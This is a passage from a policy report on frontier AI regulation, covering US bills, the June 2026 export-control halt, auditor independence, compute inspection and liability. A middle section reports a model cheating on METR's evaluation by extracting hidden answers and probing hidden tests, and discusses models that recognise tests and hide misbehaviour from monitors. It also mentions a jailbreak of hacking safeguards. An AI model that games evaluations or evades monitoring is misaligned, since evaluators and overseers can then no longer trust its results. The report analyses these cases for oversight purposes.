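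Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, including California's. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong law. Its testing requirements make that more plausible, but it gives only a narrow power to halt dangerous models.

The Senate negotiators' draft of September 2026 would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan reports that the government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. If they let officials treat a model as unsafe because its tests were inadequate, the power would work much like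 an information threshold. If officials had to prove a danger first, Heron's unclear trial would again be too little evidence to block a release.

### The export-control halt of June 2026

The US government has already halted two frontier models, using a law written for another purpose. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

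Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter. He cited laws that restrict exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic would need a licence, "until further notice", to give any foreign national access, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it gave access without one. Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

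An export licence is a form of prior permission, so the letter reversed the default for these two models in one evening. Officials didn't have to publish a finding, prove that the danger was imminent or set an end date. Anthropic had to apply for permission without an official explanation of the problem.

Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from doing hacking tasks. It argued that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The objection is serious because testers can probably find some jailbreak in every current model. But "narrow" was Anthropic's own description, and a jailbreak matters more when the underlying model is very good at hacking.

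Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. The department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The halt lasted 19 days.

Export controls can stop a model within hours, but they are poorly suited to this kind of danger. The letter barred a foreign employee of Anthropic from helping to fix the jailbreak without a licence, but did not bar an American criminal from using Fable 5 to break into a bank. It led to a general halt only because Anthropic switched off the models for everyone. A developer that could reliably check its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans.

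To prevent a repeat, the FRONTIER Act makes section 8 the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future Secretary could perhaps avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign spies. Anthropic's draft appears stricter. As CNA reports it, no other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. That would protect developers from arbitrary orders but leave the government fewer options when it had good reason for concern and could not yet prove imminent danger.

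### Congress after the November elections

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by 4 December 2026, and Associated Press reported that day that lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain. The Senate negotiations had stalled before the elections. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said in September that the committee could take up a bill only in the session between the elections and the new Congress. By November, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, he hoped instead for agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

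Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. The reported changes would let states keep stricter laws, expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. She published an outline on 19 November but had not released a bill a week later.

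Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before January. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It might not have applied to that attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

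Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any legislation as uncertain under divided government. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber. Lau and colleagues give Democratic majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. With those majorities, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives if every member voted. A halting power has a better chance of winning those votes than prior permission does, because Republicans have co-sponsored both the FRONTIER Act and Lieu's bill.

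## Who judges the information and how it is checked

Someone has to judge the quality of the information, whether the law puts the burden of proof on the developer or on the government. Heron's developer reports that eight of 40 novices succeeded with its model and five of 40 with a search engine. A reviewer must check whether those figures are true, whether the developer left anything out, and whether the figures support its conclusion that Heron is safe to release. A report can easily pass one of these checks and fail another.

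### Checking truth, completeness and inference

A reviewer needs access to the model and the developer's records to check whether the figures are true. The reviewer can recount the successes from the laboratory notes and the logs of what Heron told each novice. Reviewers rarely need to check everything. Suppose the developer reports 1,000 automated test runs and has falsified 20 of them. A random sample of 150 runs has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.85<sup>20</sup>). The reviewer still has to recognise that the run was falsified. A model can behave differently each time it attempts a task, so a rerun that disagrees with the report is only weak evidence of falsification, and the original logs are better evidence.

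Missing results are harder to find than false ones. Suppose Heron helps novices, but a small trial has a 30% chance of failing to show it. If the developer runs five such trials, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>) that Heron will look harmless in at least one. The developer could then report that trial truthfully and leave out the others.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) examined 74 trials that companies had registered with the FDA. The agency considered 38 of them, or 51%, positive. In the published articles, 94% appeared positive, because 22 of the unfavourable trials were never published and the articles on 11 others made the results look good. The FDA had a more accurate picture because it had a list of the trials. An AI law could similarly require developers to register each important test before starting it, so that a reviewer can ask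 about any test whose results are missing.

Illinois has a weaker duty to disclose. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its own framework, as in California. The summary need not include an experiment that an engineer ran outside the framework. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a summary that omitted an alarming experiment might well be misleading. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

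The last check is whether the information supports the conclusion. This takes judgment, and independent replication helps. If a university repeated the trial with 80 new volunteers and got the same numbers, that would be good evidence that the developer's report was honest. Combining the two trials would cut the margin of error on the difference in success rates from 16 percentage points to about 11, but the difference is only 7.5, so nobody would yet know whether Heron helps. A replication that reuses the same tasks also repeats any mistake in choosing them, so the university would learn more by designing its own.

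### Six possible judges

The table compares who might decide that the information on Heron is adequate.

| Judge | Expertise | Independence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best and has all the records | Very little, since it loses money by waiting | Complete, if it is willing to use it |
| Paid auditor | Good if it can hire specialists and get access | Limited when the developer chooses and pays it | Usually none |
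| Public institute | Can be very good, depending on its budget | Good with respect to companies, less so with respect to ministers | Usually none |
| Regulator | Varies, and often relies on the company's data | Similar to an institute's, but companies have more reason to lobby it | Strong if a statute grants it |
| Court | Little of its own, so it relies on each side's experts | Strong | Strong, but only when someone brings a case |
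| International committee | Depends on whom governments send | Good with respect to companies, but members pursue national interests | Strong if a treaty requires its consent |

The judges that know most about a model tend to have the most to lose by refusing it. Public institutes are a partial exception, but they are small. *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the American think tank Third Way, says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $15 million, which is too little to assess models reliably. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 13 hours. Testing by the centre is also voluntary, so a company can decline it. Third Way wants vetting to be mandatory and models that fail it to be barred from public release.

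A government can sometimes hold back an AI model without such a law. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily in June 2026 and restricted Anthropic's models the same month. The group calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Such requests can work quickly, but outsiders can't tell what evidence the officials had or what more they wanted.

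It would make sense to divide the work between private auditors and a public body. A competent private auditor can check whether the figures are true and complete if it has access, because these are questions of fact. A public body has a better claim to decide whether the figures are good enough, because that depends partly on how much risk the public should bear. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the Senate would do part of this. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Department of Energy would attack models at least as hard as it expects real attackers to, and would arrange blind evaluations and outside assessments where feasible. But the bill would not require anyone to be satisfied with the results before a model is released.

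### Who hires the auditor

Illinois is the only state that requires outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. Starting in 2028, large developers must hire a third party with experience in frontier safety each year to check that they have complied with the law's rules on frameworks, reports and honest statements. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act once had a similar requirement but lost it during months of negotiations under heavy industry influence.

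The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on company premises and forbid note-taking. The audit report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain the auditor's methods. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state. The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see it. Officials may therefore see only the developer's stated reason for a redaction, even if the redacted passage contains the auditor's most worrying finding.

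The auditor also only has to check whether the developer followed its own framework. If Heron's developer promises in its framework to run one easy test, and runs it, the auditor should report that it complied. This helps establish whether the developer is telling the truth, but the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the test was enough and can't stop a release.

In Illinois, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but not on terms that depend on the audit's results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. These rules address the most direct conflicts of interest, but the Act still lets the developer hire a different auditor next time. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from Heron's developer and hopes to keep the work for eight years. A harsh report in the first year could cost it $35 million in later fees, even if that year's payment didn't change.

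There is good experimental evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed. Illinois adopted none of them. A state could collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors itself,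 which would cost the developers no more than hiring their own.

California has focused on who may call themselves an auditor. Its SB 813, signed in September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to set up a process for designating "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets a developer pay such an organisation "reasonable market rates", again without tying payment to the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons including conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity. The law does not require anyone to hire one of these organisations, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry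 McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may then sell or conduct the audits the law covers, the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. An earlier draft also barred such jobs for 12 months afterwards. Without that longer ban, an auditor can join Heron's developer as soon as the audit ends, and may have had the job in mind while writing the report.

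The FRONTIER Act in Congress would give the government more control over the market. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, an Under Secretary of Commerce would license verification organisations. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years, would have to retain a licensed organisation continuously and show it unredacted records at any time. Developers below that threshold but with revenue above $50 million and $1 billion of such spending would need only an annual compliance audit. Unlike the auditor in Illinois, the licensed organisation would judge whether the safeguards are good enough, but it could not itself block a release.

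The developer would still choose its verifier from those with a licence. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, welcomes competition between verifiers and notes that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves unreliable in practice. This improves on a market in which only the client can dismiss the auditor. But competition can also reward the verifiers that are easiest to satisfy. If a verifier approves poor safeguards against a pathogen, the mistake may not be discovered until someone releases the pathogen, when competition on quality can no longer prevent the harm. The bill would partly guard against this by having Congress's audit office report every year on how independent the verifiers are from the AI industry.

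Developers have also made proposals. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, recommends that the law require frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Because developers would engage the evaluators themselves, legislators would still have to settle who decides which evaluators qualify and whether a developer could drop one it disliked. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this, and Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI followed in November. Embedded evaluators can watch decisions being made instead of reading about them months later, as an annual auditor does. But no law requires companies to keep these pledges, so a company could presumably remove its evaluators when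 their presence was most inconvenient.

### How the voting rule changes the standard

When a committee judges the evidence, its voting rule affects how much evidence the developer needs, even if the treaty's text is the same. Suppose five states must decide whether tests of Heron have put a low enough limit on how often it takes a destructive action. The highest limits they would accept are, respectively, 5%, 3%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. By the rule of three, the developer can establish a 1% limit with 300 trials without a destructive action, which satisfies three of the five states and is enough for Heron to pass by majority vote. If the committee decides by consensus, the developer must also satisfy the strictest state, which takes 30,000 such trials.

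Consensus becomes harder to reach as a committee grows. If each member independently has a 90% chance of accepting the evidence, a ten-state committee will accept it unanimously only 35% of the time, and a twenty-state committee only 12% of the time. If the ten-state committee needed just seven votes, it would accept the same evidence about 99% of the time. These figures are simplified, since governments influence each other in practice, but a treaty that decides by consensus will tend to get stricter each time another state joins.

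Under a majority rule, members who rightly doubt a test result can be outvoted. This matters most when only one or two members have the staff to examine a test properly. In a body of ten, for example, eight members without experts might vote with their allies and overrule the two that found the flaw. CRAMRA, the Antarctic minerals convention, required consensus to open an area but only weighted majorities to grant permits inside it.

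Requiring consensus favours caution only if the activity is forbidden by default. If Heron is already on the market and the committee needs consensus to halt it, the state least worried about the danger can block the halt. A treaty could therefore require broad agreement to admit a model but only a few votes to suspend it.

### Testing a model that cheats

Even a capable evaluator with good access may be unable to interpret its results. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a suite of over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

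The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, and in others it put code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same basic setup. METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end.

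How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the evaluator drops the runs with cheating. Each choice is defensible. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it could do the task honestly, but it might have been able to, and finding a way around the rules is a skill that matters for hacking.

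If a law required further testing for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the limit by METR's usual method and far above it by the most generous one. METR considered none of the time-horizon figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This approach is reasonable when the main test has failed, but it made METR, an outside evaluator, depend on OpenAI's own measurements.

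METR had better access than many evaluators get, including a version of the model without its usual safeguards and the raw text of its reasoning. In return, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, and that both sides understood it to be about confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns the public not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight or accountability". A law could easily prevent such blocking by giving evaluators a right to publish their conclusions, while letting the developer remove only technical secrets.

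Models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest models, scored 0.83 at telling test transcripts from real ones, compared with 0.92 for people. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Newer models may well do better. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol had considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

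Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during those tests. The regulators' measurements were accurate, but in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The equivalent check for Heron is to compare its test results with the records of what it does in the developer's own offices.

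Those records can be ambiguous too. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and hiding its misbehaviour, because a company that notices such things would probably notice worse ones. If a later model appeared to behave much better, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Suppose OpenAI's monitors caught 50 incidents with one model and five with the next. The second model may misbehave a tenth as often, or it may be better at hiding its misbehaviour. An evaluator could plant 100 fake incidents and count how many the monitors catch. If they catch 90, the drop is more likely to be real, though a clever model might hide things that the evaluator would not think to plant. METR believes that a traditional test before release can't resolve this, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

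### Looking for undeclared training

All of these checks work only if the judge knows Heron exists. A law that covers training also needs a way to find a developer that trains a model in secret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the usual reason for optimism, that computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". It comes from physical chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

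How detectable it is depends on the threshold. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would then take

10<sup>26</sup> / (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could finish in 100 days with 29,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, these would draw roughly 40 megawatts, enough for a small city and hard to hide from the electricity company. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need 2,900 chips and about 4 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre. Among the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the lowest threshold is 10<sup>21</sup>. One server with eight chips could pass that in four days, and no inspector could hope to find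 every such server.

Chip accounting would start from the manufacturers' sales records. Owners would register each chip's serial number and location, report when they sold or scrapped it, and let inspectors count the chips. Suppose a country has bought a million H100s and its registered data centres contain 970,000. The missing 3% might have broken down, or they might be in a warehouse running a secret 10<sup>26</sup>-FLOP training run. The accounts would need an error below 3% to be much use, and smuggling makes that harder to achieve. Newer chips are several times faster, so fewer missing ones would be enough for such a run.

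The inspectors would also need to know what the registered chips are doing. A developer could declare that a data centre serves customers, then train a model there at night. Ordinary training makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, which shows up in network traffic and power use. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because much of the work is the model attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. Owners could keep tamper-proof logs of each large job, but companies and governments will be reluctant to show them to outsiders. Researchers have yet to demonstrate a way to verify chip use that would convince a hostile government without revealing secrets.

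Surprise inspections help even when the records are poor. If inspectors visit 10% of a country's large data centres each month, chosen at random, a three-month training run at one site has about a 27% chance of a visit (1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>). If they visit 30%, the chance is about 66%. A visit will detect the run only if the inspectors recognise it and the developer can't move it to another site in time. A state can back up inspections with search warrants within its own borders, but abroad it would need inspectors authorised by a treaty or the other government's consent.

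Inspection also gets harder as algorithms improve, because developers need less computing power to train an equally capable model. If the computing power needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,200 in two years. The regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then have many more data centres to watch.

Employees may notice what inspectors miss. A frontier training run involves engineers, security staff and people who order the chips, and any one of them could report it. Large developers in Illinois must run an anonymous reporting process, update the employee who made the report every month, and give directors a summary every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Employees can also use a hotline at the attorney general's office. New York's law has no whistleblower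 provisions. The Illinois law defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, so it probably would not cover an electrician who noticed that a supposedly empty building needed 40 megawatts.

Whistleblowers are least useful against a government that trains a model in secret, since it can classify the project and imprison anyone who talks about it. A rival state might still learn of the project from a spy or an intercepted message. The rival would then have to choose between keeping quiet and showing other governments evidence that could expose its source.

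## Making the operator liable as well

A regulator that admits Heron on adequate information can still be wrong, because the tests may have missed a danger. Liability, the duty to pay for harm, covers dangers that were missed before permission was given. In the Antarctic convention, Article 4 sets the information threshold and Article 8 makes the operator liable. The operator is whoever carries out the activity, which for AI is usually the developer.

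Liability also gives a developer a reason to keep looking for dangers after it has permission. Once Heron has passed the required tests, the threshold gives the developer no further reason to search, but the developer will still have to pay if an undiscovered danger causes harm. The strength of this incentive depends on how much the developer could pay.

### When liability works better than regulation

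*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation suits an activity: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each method costs to run. Heron's developer knows more about the risk than any official, which favours liability. But it might be unable to pay for the harm from a pandemic, and perhaps nobody would ever trace the pathogen to Heron. Both possibilities favour regulation.

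Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, turns the comparison into mathematics. A company spends *x* on care, which leaves a chance *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best spending for society minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

A company that faces liability instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the value of the company's assets. If victims always sue and the company can always pay, the two expressions are the same, and the company takes the right amount of care without any regulation. Otherwise it usually takes too little.

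Suppose the chance of an accident is 1% if a developer spends nothing on care and 1%/(1 + *x*) if it spends *x* billion dollars, so that the first billion halves the risk. An accident would do $400 billion of harm with one developer's model and $1.6 trillion with another's. The first developer should spend $1 billion and the second $3 billion. A regulator that knows only the average harm, $1 trillion, would make both spend about $2.16 billion. The safer developer would spend more than twice what it should, and the more dangerous one too little. Full liability would lead each to choose the right amount, because each knows its own model.

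Using both regulation and liability is often best. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), which gives the detailed version of the model, shows that a regulator can often set a lower standard when companies are also liable, because liability will lead the most dangerous ones to exceed it. But if companies are very unlikely to be sued, or have very few assets compared with the harm, no company will do more than the regulator requires, so regulation alone works just as well.

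An information threshold changes this comparison because it makes developers disclose what they know to the regulator. If the regulator could tell the two developers apart, it could require $1 billion of one and $3 billion of the other. Developers may also learn from the regulator. Shavell extends the model to a case in which the regulator knows something about the risk that companies do not, as an institute might after testing AI models from every developer.

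### A company that cannot pay for its accident

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, which is one-twentieth of the expected harm.

With the same formula for care, the first dollar the developer spends prevents about $10 of expected harm but saves the developer only 50 cents, so a developer that cares only about money spends nothing. Making the harm worse wouldn't change this. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, points out in Noema that if an accident would already bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care how large the accident is.

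Several arrangements could supply more money. The table shows what each would do if insurers charged exactly the expected cost of claims. In the industry fund, each of the ten members pays up to $20 billion after any member's accident.

| Arrangement | Money available to victims | Developer's expected cost before spending on care | Spending on care that pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | None |
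| Compulsory insurance of $200 billion, with a premium that follows the risk | $250 billion | $2.5 billion | About $0.6 billion |
| Industry fund | $230 billion | $0.5 billion, plus a share of its rivals' accidents | None |
| Free state guarantee for everything above the developer's assets | $1 trillion | $0.5 billion | None |
| State guarantee with a fee that follows the risk | $1 trillion | $10 billion | About $2.2 billion |

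A free state guarantee pays every victim but doesn't make AI safer, because taxpayers bear the other 95% of the risk. Charging developers for the guarantee solves that problem only if somebody can estimate the risk and lower the fee when a developer takes more care. Likewise, compulsory insurance helps victims but gives careful developers no advantage over careless ones if they all pay the same premium.

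Insurance also can't cover the full $1 trillion, because the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, have less capital than that combined. A law that required full private cover would therefore ban the model, however much people knew about it. A fair state fee would probably ban it too, since few companies worth $50 billion could pay $10 billion a year.

Adding ordinary liability to an information threshold would do almost nothing to make such a developer safer. The threshold is needed to make the developer look for the danger, a safety condition to stop it if the danger is too great, and insurance or public money to compensate the victims if everyone turns out to be wrong. Liability does more to prevent accidents the developer can pay for. For example, the developer would bear the full cost of an accident that did $5 billion of damage.

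### What Article 8 required

Under CRAMRA, the operator would be strictly liable, meaning it would pay whether or not it was careless. If an oil company's well leaked, the company would owe compensation for the environmental damage, including a payment if nobody restored the site. It would also have to reimburse anyone who reasonably spent money on containing the leak, and pay for deaths, injuries, property damage and losses to established uses of the area that arose directly from the environmental damage. Ordinary law would govern other injuries, such as a worker's fall on the rig.

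The company could escape liability only if it proved that the damage was directly caused by a natural disaster that was exceptional even for Antarctica and that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, or by war or terrorism that no reasonable precaution could have stopped. A claimant's intentional or grossly negligent conduct could also reduce what the company owed them if it had contributed to the damage, but ordinary carelessness could not. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Polar Prospects* (1989), written for the US Congress, gives the example of a ship that crashes into an offshore rig. The rig's operator might well have to pay, and could then try to recover the money from whoever caused the crash.

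Even an operator with a complete defence had to respond to the emergency. If an unforeseeable earthquake broke a well, the company might owe no compensation, but it would still have to contain the oil. An AI law could similarly require Heron's developer to shut down stolen copies where it can and help victims secure their systems, whoever turns out to be legally responsible for the theft.

The operator's sponsoring state was also liable, but only in part. It was liable for damage that would not have happened or continued if it had carried out its own duties under the convention, and it owed only what the operator and other sources had not paid. Suppose a spill does $3 billion of damage and the company can pay $1 billion. The sponsor could owe the other $2 billion if it had certified a company that it should have known was incompetent, but it would owe nothing if it had supervised the company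 properly. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the negotiators could not agree to make a diligent sponsor pay.

A separate treaty, the liability protocol, was to fill that gap. It had to provide money when the operator could not pay, had a defence or had reached a limit on its liability, and when nobody could trace the damage to a source. Unless the negotiators found another effective method, the protocol had to create a fund and set rules for paying into it, topping it up and reimbursing emergency costs. It also had to establish a tribunal or some other way to decide claims, and it could limit liability where justified.

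The negotiators postponed these details because they could not settle them. They wanted operators to compensate victims fully without making mining too expensive to attempt. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that industry feared liability limits so high that no project would make money, while some environmental groups feared limits that were too low.

Article 8(9) barred a state from applying for an exploration or development permit until the liability protocol was in force for that state. The Commission's members had to adopt the protocol by consensus, and it then had to go through the same ratification procedure as the convention. The convention could therefore enter into force without allowing any exploration wells. A state that opposed mining could have blocked the protocol by objecting to its limits on liability, even if every scientist agreed that the information about a site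 was adequate.

Prospecting did not have to wait, but in the meantime states had to let claimants sue prospectors in their national courts and let the Commission sue for environmental damage. The Commission's right to sue was useful because a damaged seabed has no owner to bring a case.

Without Article 8(9), companies might have been drilling for years while governments argued about who would pay for a spill. But it also required a second negotiation in which every member had a veto. A national legislature could get most of the benefit more easily by writing the liability rules into the same statute as the threshold. A treaty on AI could start with basic rules on liability and insurance that apply until states agree on better ones.

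### How nuclear law pays for accidents

Nuclear power already has a complete system of this kind. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 channels liability to the operator, so people harmed by a reactor don't have to work out which supplier was at fault. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners must assume all liability for nuclear damages that courts award to the public. After a severe release, they must also waive most of their legal defences.

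Two layers of insurance provide the money. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private cover, and the rule in eCFR requires large power reactors to have both this cover and membership of an industry pool. If damage exceeds $500 million, the operator of each reactor in the pool owes up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, that comes to about $15 billion, and a possible 5% surcharge would bring the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion. The industry is not liable beyond that total. Congress would then decide whether to provide more, and the act does not specify where that money would come from.

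The system has handled small accidents well. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and the insurance pools eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. No American accident has yet needed the second layer.

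A much larger accident would be harder to pay for. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident at one American site would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, about half that amount. Victims might also have to wait for the money, because operators don't have to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor into the pool. At that rate, collecting $158 million for each reactor would take more than six years.

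The pool does much more to compensate victims than to encourage the operator to prevent accidents. An owner with one reactor pays at most about $166 million towards the second layer after its own accident, around 1% of the total, although it would also lose an expensive plant. The other owners pay nearly all the rest. Owners therefore have a good reason to watch each other, and after Three Mile Island the industry set up an institute that inspects its members' plants. AI developers in a similar fund might do the same, or they might prefer not to show their models to rivals.

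Critics call the cap a subsidy, because nuclear companies avoid the full cost of their worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a reliable source of payment, perhaps faster than through ordinary lawsuits. Both can be right. In the example of the developer worth $50 billion, a $16 billion cap would reduce its expected loss from $0.5 billion to $0.16 billion, but victims could be better off if the law also guaranteed that the money existed.

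Drawing on this history, Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that clear liability and compulsory insurance for AI can direct money towards modelling risks and designing safer systems. This would help later regulation but not replace it. Insurers have to estimate the risk to set a price, which produces some of the information that an information threshold would require.

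The comparison has limits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which examines nuclear energy alongside healthcare and cybersecurity, reports that commentators disagree about how closely AI law should follow the law for high-risk industries. A reactor accident happens at a known site, and investigators can measure the radiation, but Heron might contribute to a cyberattack through a customer, a stolen copy or an agent running on someone else's servers. Nuclear law also lets small reactors carry less insurance, on the reasonable assumption that they can do less damage. But a small AI company can build a dangerous model, so its insurance should depend on what the model can do.

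### Strict liability and punitive damages for AI

American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already applies to AI developers. Families have sued OpenAI and Character Technologies over suicides they blame on chatbots. But claimants usually have to prove negligence, meaning the developer failed to take reasonable care. This is difficult when nobody yet knows what reasonable care for a frontier model involves.

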